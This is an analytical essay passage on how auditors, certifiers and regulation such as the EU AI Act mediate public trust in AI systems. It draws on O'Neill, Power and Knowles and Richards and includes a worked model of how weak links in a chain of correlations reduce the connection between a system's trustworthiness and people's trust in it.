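Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, point out that most people never choose the AI that affects them. A job applicant may face screening software that an employer bought, often without knowing it. Such people can't assess each system or refuse to use a bad one, so their distrust puts little pressure on companies. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public needs "the sanction of authority" rather than trust in individual systems. By this they mean assurance from auditors who have the skill to examine AI and the power to enforce their decisions.

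Knowles and Richards draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens to explain how people come to trust an institution they can't inspect. Giddens describes three parts of an institution's structure. "Signification" is the shared meaning of its symbols, such as a doctor's white coat. "Legitimation" is its norms, which people can see when it punishes those who break them. "Domination" is the power of its officials, which is easier to trust when others can check it. For AI, this kind of trust would require an agreed meaning for words such as "fair", visible penalties for harmful systems, and regulators with real legal powers. Knowles and Richards also want a body of decided cases, similar to case law, so that regulators treat similar systems alike. In 2021 they thought most of this remained to be built.

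People judge an institution largely by how its representatives behave, which sociologists call "facework". The public's view of the whole regime improves when a regulator announces that it has stopped the use of a harmful system, and worsens when many companies certify themselves. Knowles and Richards think that explaining to the public how a model works also worsens this view, because it implies that people have to check the system for themselves.

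A drawback of this kind of trust is that it doesn't distinguish between approved products. A patient who trusts scan readers because regulators keep bad ones off the market will trust every permitted product equally. In the earlier example, 18% of the products the strict certifier approved were unsound, and the patient would have no way of knowing which. If people stop judging systems for themselves, institutions have to filter out bad ones more reliably than they would if buyers also used their own judgement.

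The main objection is that lay people can't judge the examiners either. A patient who doesn't understand a scan reader probably doesn't understand the laboratory that tested it, or the body that accredited the laboratory. In *The quest for trustworthiness*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2009) asks how patients and citizens without expertise can judge experts in medicine and science.

The lecture *What makes a Good Auditor* suggests that people usually need to judge whether a particular person or body is honest, competent and reliable about a particular claim, rather than whether a whole profession is trustworthy. They can often find indirect evidence for that judgement. Shoppers who know little about computers can still compare specifications, brands and guarantees. Savers can avoid a bank that makes too many mistakes and can't answer sensible questions.

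The hospital's purchasing committee could assess a laboratory in the same way, by asking who paid for the test, how many products the laboratory has failed, which scanners the test images came from, and how earlier products performed after they passed. The committee doesn't need to understand neural networks to ask these questions, or to be suspicious of a laboratory that has never failed a client's product.

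The committee should not rely on the laboratory's popularity. O'Neill mentions a 2007 poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. These figures measure attitudes to a profession, not whether a particular doctor deserves trust. If each of fifty hospitals uses a laboratory because the others do, their agreement is no evidence that its tests are good.

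Indirect evidence can also be false. O'Neill points out that untrustworthy people must hide their untrustworthiness to succeed, and that supposedly shrewd professionals entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. The committee should therefore give most weight to evidence the laboratory doesn't control, such as another laboratory's repeat of its tests. Few patients will look for such evidence, so they depend on the hospital to ask for it. People can justifiably trust a system because its examiners do, but only if someone with no stake in the answer has checked the examiners' record.

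### When checking improves conduct

Institutions are supposed to make companies behave better as well as inform the public. O'Neill's basic reason is that people have an incentive to act well if somebody will detect and punish bad conduct. The Gujarat pollution experiment supports this, since plants polluted less once their auditors had a reason to report pollution accurately.

Outsiders can currently check few of the claims that AI developers make. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards (short descriptions that accompany published models) and 24 reports from HELM, a project that evaluates language models. Only 38.1% of the claims had good support, and 20.1% had none. Support was weakest for safety claims, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a developer that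 exaggerates one is unlikely to be caught.

Some researchers hope to solve this with technology. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), an overview of a meeting held in San Francisco in May, describes methods that could let outsiders verify a system's safety and security. One is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A vendor might use it to prove a claim about a scan reader while keeping the model secret.

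The best-known objection to the spread of checking comes from Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics. His book *The Audit Society* (1997) examined how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors can't observe everything an organisation does, so they tend to examine its internal controls and records, and the organisation learns to produce what they look for. The audit may then become a ritual with little connection to the work, or it may change the work as staff concentrate on whatever leaves a record.

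Suppose a vendor has 100 staff-days to prepare each release of its scan reader and spends 80 on testing and 20 on documents. A new audit covers only the documents, so the vendor moves 30 days from testing to documents. Its records improve and it passes the audit, but it now finds fewer faults. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, responds to critics of *The Audit Society* with a model of the audit trail as a "formative process", in which keeping a record for auditors can gradually shape how an organisation works.

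O'Neill similarly complains that doctors have to give patients consent forms that many can't understand, and that the signature protects the doctor without informing the patient. She also finds it striking that polls generally showed trust falling over two or three decades of stricter accountability. This doesn't prove that accountability reduces trust, because audits may have exposed real failings, or people may have trusted institutions too much before. We can't distinguish these explanations using polls that measure only trust.

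*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) extends the criticism to technical proofs. To verify a claim about an AI system by computation, researchers first have to turn a complicated practical question into a precise one. The paper argues that existing methods make systematic errors in this step, which leave loopholes for dishonest developers and lead people to trust the process too much.

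A vendor might prove that a hospital is running exactly the model that a laboratory tested. The proof would rule out that the vendor had secretly substituted another model, but it wouldn't show that the scans used in the test resembled the hospital's. A purchasing manager who hears that the product is "mathematically verified" could easily assume that it does well on the hospital's own patients.

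Technical verification also doesn't remove the need to trust people. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) discusses confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data while a program processes it. Users still have to trust the companies that design and make the chip, including how they handle the encryption keys. Current versions also give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and generally can't handle the largest models.

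O'Neill would keep checks but calls for "more intelligent accountability" that gives non-experts evidence they can understand. Paris and colleagues would also keep them, and want verification to combine technical and non-technical methods. In Gujarat, auditors could measure the same chimneys under both systems, but only the new system gave them good reason to report accurately. Making conduct checkable therefore improves it only when the checker has a reason to be accurate and examines the conduct itself instead of documents about it.

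### Acceptable risk and what people need to know

A certificate issued in good faith can still assess the wrong thing. Defenders of certification can reply that some simplification is unavoidable. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (Ho and Caals, 2024) presents the Act as a way to divide the work of judging AI among the companies that supply it, the organisations that use it, and public authorities, because no doctor has time to investigate every system she depends on. The Act sets requirements that vary with a system's level of risk. Ho and Caals call these requirements "proxies of trustworthiness" because they stand in for qualities that users can't observe. They accept that the standard proxies won't be adequate for experimental systems, for which the Act provides supervised trials.

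In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) criticise the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act for using "acceptable" risk as a proxy for trustworthiness. Deciding what is acceptable involves a value judgement, and the proposal left most such judgements to developers, who want to sell their systems.

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the alternative. Suppose an AI system that reads scans misses 10% of tumours. That may be a reasonable risk for a clinic where patients wait two months for a radiologist, but not for a hospital whose radiologists miss only 5%. Neither can rely on a vendor's blanket statement that the risk is acceptable to decide whether to use the product.

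The people who bear the risk may have other concerns. Laux and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in the public sector, 33 of them empirical. One study in Japan found that people trusted chatbots less for questions about parental support than for questions about sorting waste. The proposal classed neither use as high-risk, so its categories missed a difference that mattered to the public. None of the empirical studies had participants from the EU, so the review can't show how people there would respond. Everett and colleagues give the starker example of autonomous weapons, which could be more efficient than soldiers. People strongly distrust them, largely because they consider them less moral, and a certificate of accuracy would not address that concern.

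Laux and colleagues also warn that companies could exploit what people find reassuring. Several studies in their review found that people trust automated decisions more when a human remains involved. A developer could therefore add a supervisor who approves nearly everything, which would increase trust without making the system safer.

They also argue that a company or public body has to maintain trustworthiness through continued checks, communication and accountability, rather than establish it with a single verdict before sale. This matters especially in public services, because a person who claims benefits can't switch to another welfare office.

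The EU changed parts of the proposed AI Act before adopting it in 2024, but acceptable risk remains part of the test for high-risk systems. *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the adopted Act aims to promote trustworthy AI without setting an explicit goal for human trust. A provider could therefore meet every requirement while the public trusted its product far too much or too little.

Regulators need a threshold because they have to decide whether a company may sell a product, and "acceptable risk" is a sensible basis for that decision. It is a poor guide to how far a hospital should depend on the product. To judge that, the hospital needs to know the miss rate, the conditions of the test and how the product compares with its own doctors. Regulators could require vendors to publish these facts beside the certification mark, because the certificate alone shows that people may use the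 system but doesn't help them judge when to believe it.

### Decisions without a right answer

Even if institutions supply the right facts, calibrated trust may not be the right aim. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in the path in thick fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. The tool was accurate and the hiker was right to believe it, but that isn't enough to show that the decision was good.

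Benk and Sokol distinguish between "small-world" and "large-world" problems. In a small-world problem, people know the options and possible outcomes, and they know or can find out the probabilities. In a large-world problem, they may not know all the outcomes or even what they want. Calibration works for small-world problems because the question is fixed, there is a right answer to compare with the machine's, and the standard for judging the machine's answer is stable.

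A biopsy can usually settle whether a scan shows a tumour, so that question is close to a small-world problem. Whether a frail 85-year-old should have the tumour removed is much more open. She may be unsure how to weigh a longer life against months of recovery, and discussing it with an AI adviser may change her priorities. If it does, there is no fixed standard for judging how trustworthy the advice was.

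People who ask how far to trust an AI system can also overlook the earlier choice of whether to delegate to it. Following its advice is a form of delegation, which Benk and Sokol treat as only one way to handle uncertainty. People can also follow a rule, proceed in small steps or rely on routine. A hospital that asks only how much to trust an AI that reads scans may never consider hiring another radiologist or starting with a three-month trial.

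More specific trust would answer part of this objection. The hiking tool was reliable about distance but gave no information about shelter. A hiker who trusted it only about distance would have been well calibrated and might still have looked for trees. But this reply doesn't help the patient whose priorities change during the conversation.

Benk and Sokol accept calibrating trust for well-defined problems but object to using calibration as a general-purpose standard. Calibrated trust is therefore still a reasonable aim for most certificates of narrow products. For a chatbot that gives advice about surgery, a certificate could cover the accuracy of its medical facts, and perhaps whether it mentions alternatives, but not whether its recommendation was right for the patient.

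As mentioned earlier, philosophers also object to calibrated trust in AI on the grounds that nobody can really trust a machine, because it has no good will. Everett and colleagues quote the slogan "people trust people, not technology" and report the worry that talk of trusting AI may be misleading or even dangerous. One danger is that it draws attention away from those who built and sold the system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that philosophers disagree about what trust is and how it relates to reliance, so the dispute isn't settled.

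Those who argue for institutions can accommodate this objection by speaking of reliance on machines and reserving "trust" for people and organisations. The aim would then be for a radiologist to rely on the scan reader when it is likely to be right, and for the hospital to trust the laboratory that tested it. This wording usefully directs trust towards those who can accept responsibility. Ho and Caals give a reason to keep the word "trust" for institutions. A patient may find that a hospital has excellent procedures but still not trust it, because she doubts that its staff care about patients or will follow them faithfully.

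But replacing "trust" with "reliance" everywhere would hide the difference between willing and unwilling dependence. A person whose welfare claim goes through an algorithm has to rely on it, even if they don't want to. Counting such people as satisfied users would hide the problem that Knowles and Richards describe. If trust means only a willingness to depend on something, it doesn't require the machine to have good will, and both words remain useful.

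### How weak links compound

Even if every premise is roughly true, small losses at each stage can leave people's trust only weakly related to a system's quality. Suppose that, across many products, trustworthiness correlates at 0.8 with the evidence assessors gather, the evidence at 0.7 with the grade on the certificate, and the grade at 0.6 with people's trust. These figures are illustrative, and probably no one has measured all three links for the same set of AI systems.

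If each stage depends linearly on the one before it and on nothing else except random noise, the chain is:

evidence = 0.8 × trustworthiness + noise

grade = 0.7 × evidence + noise

trust = 0.6 × grade + noise

Here every quantity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Substituting each line into the next gives a correlation between trustworthiness and trust of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.34. Its square is 0.11, so differences in trustworthiness account for only 11% of the variation in trust. If all the quantities follow bell curves, the more trusted of two randomly chosen products will be the more trustworthy one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

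Since people don't always act on their trust, a further link of 0.7 from trust to reliance would reduce the correlation to 0.24.

Improving one link helps less than one might hope. The next table shows what happens to the original 0.34 when one thing changes:

| Change | Correlation between trustworthiness and trust |
|---|---|
| Evidence reflects trustworthiness perfectly | 0.42 |
| Grades reflect the evidence perfectly | 0.48 |
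| Trust follows the grades perfectly | 0.56 |
| People also learn from using the product | 0.64 |
| Vendors of worse products advertise more | 0.22 |

In the last two rows, trust no longer depends only on the certificate. In the row on use, experience gives trustworthiness a direct weight of 0.3 in people's trust, while the grade keeps its weight of 0.6, so experience adds 0.3 to the original 0.34. In the other row, advertising has a weight of 0.3 in people's trust and a correlation of −0.4 with trustworthiness, so it subtracts 0.12. A second source of information can therefore strengthen a weak link between trust and trustworthiness or weaken it further.

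The assumption of linearity matters too. Suppose half of all products are sound. Of the sound ones, 10% get a low test score, 60% a middling score and 30% a high one. Of the unsound ones, 60% score low, 10% middling and 30% high, perhaps because some vendors trained their models on the test scans. The certifier passes only products with high scores. If the three scores count as 1, 2 and 3, the score has a correlation of 0.31 with soundness and 0.85 with certification. Under linearity, the correlation between soundness and certification would be the product of these, 0.27. But 30% of both groups pass, so the true correlation is zero and the certificate provides no evidence of soundness.

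Correlation can also understate a certificate's value. If a few terrible products cause most of the harm, a certifier that excludes only those will prevent much of the harm while hardly changing the correlation. A high correlation doesn't guarantee calibration either, as the radiologist's ratings of three scan readers showed earlier.

How much people learn from experience with an AI system varies greatly. In the bacterial-infestation experiment described earlier, once people had used the system, its reliability had more influence than its certificate. Radiologists learn more slowly, because missed tumours take time to appear. A rejected job applicant may learn nothing, since employers rarely reveal whether software made the decision or whether it was wrong. Knowles and Richards argue that the public is generally in the applicant's position, with little expertise and often no idea that AI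 is involved. The people who depend most on institutions are therefore the least able to learn from experience that a certificate is misleading.

Other people's experience can partly make up for what individuals cannot learn from their own. Knowles and Richards want institutions to announce when they find and withdraw a harmful system, and they regard lawsuits as an important way to develop norms. If one rejected applicant proves in court that a screening program discriminated, thousands of others learn something they could not have discovered from their own rejections.
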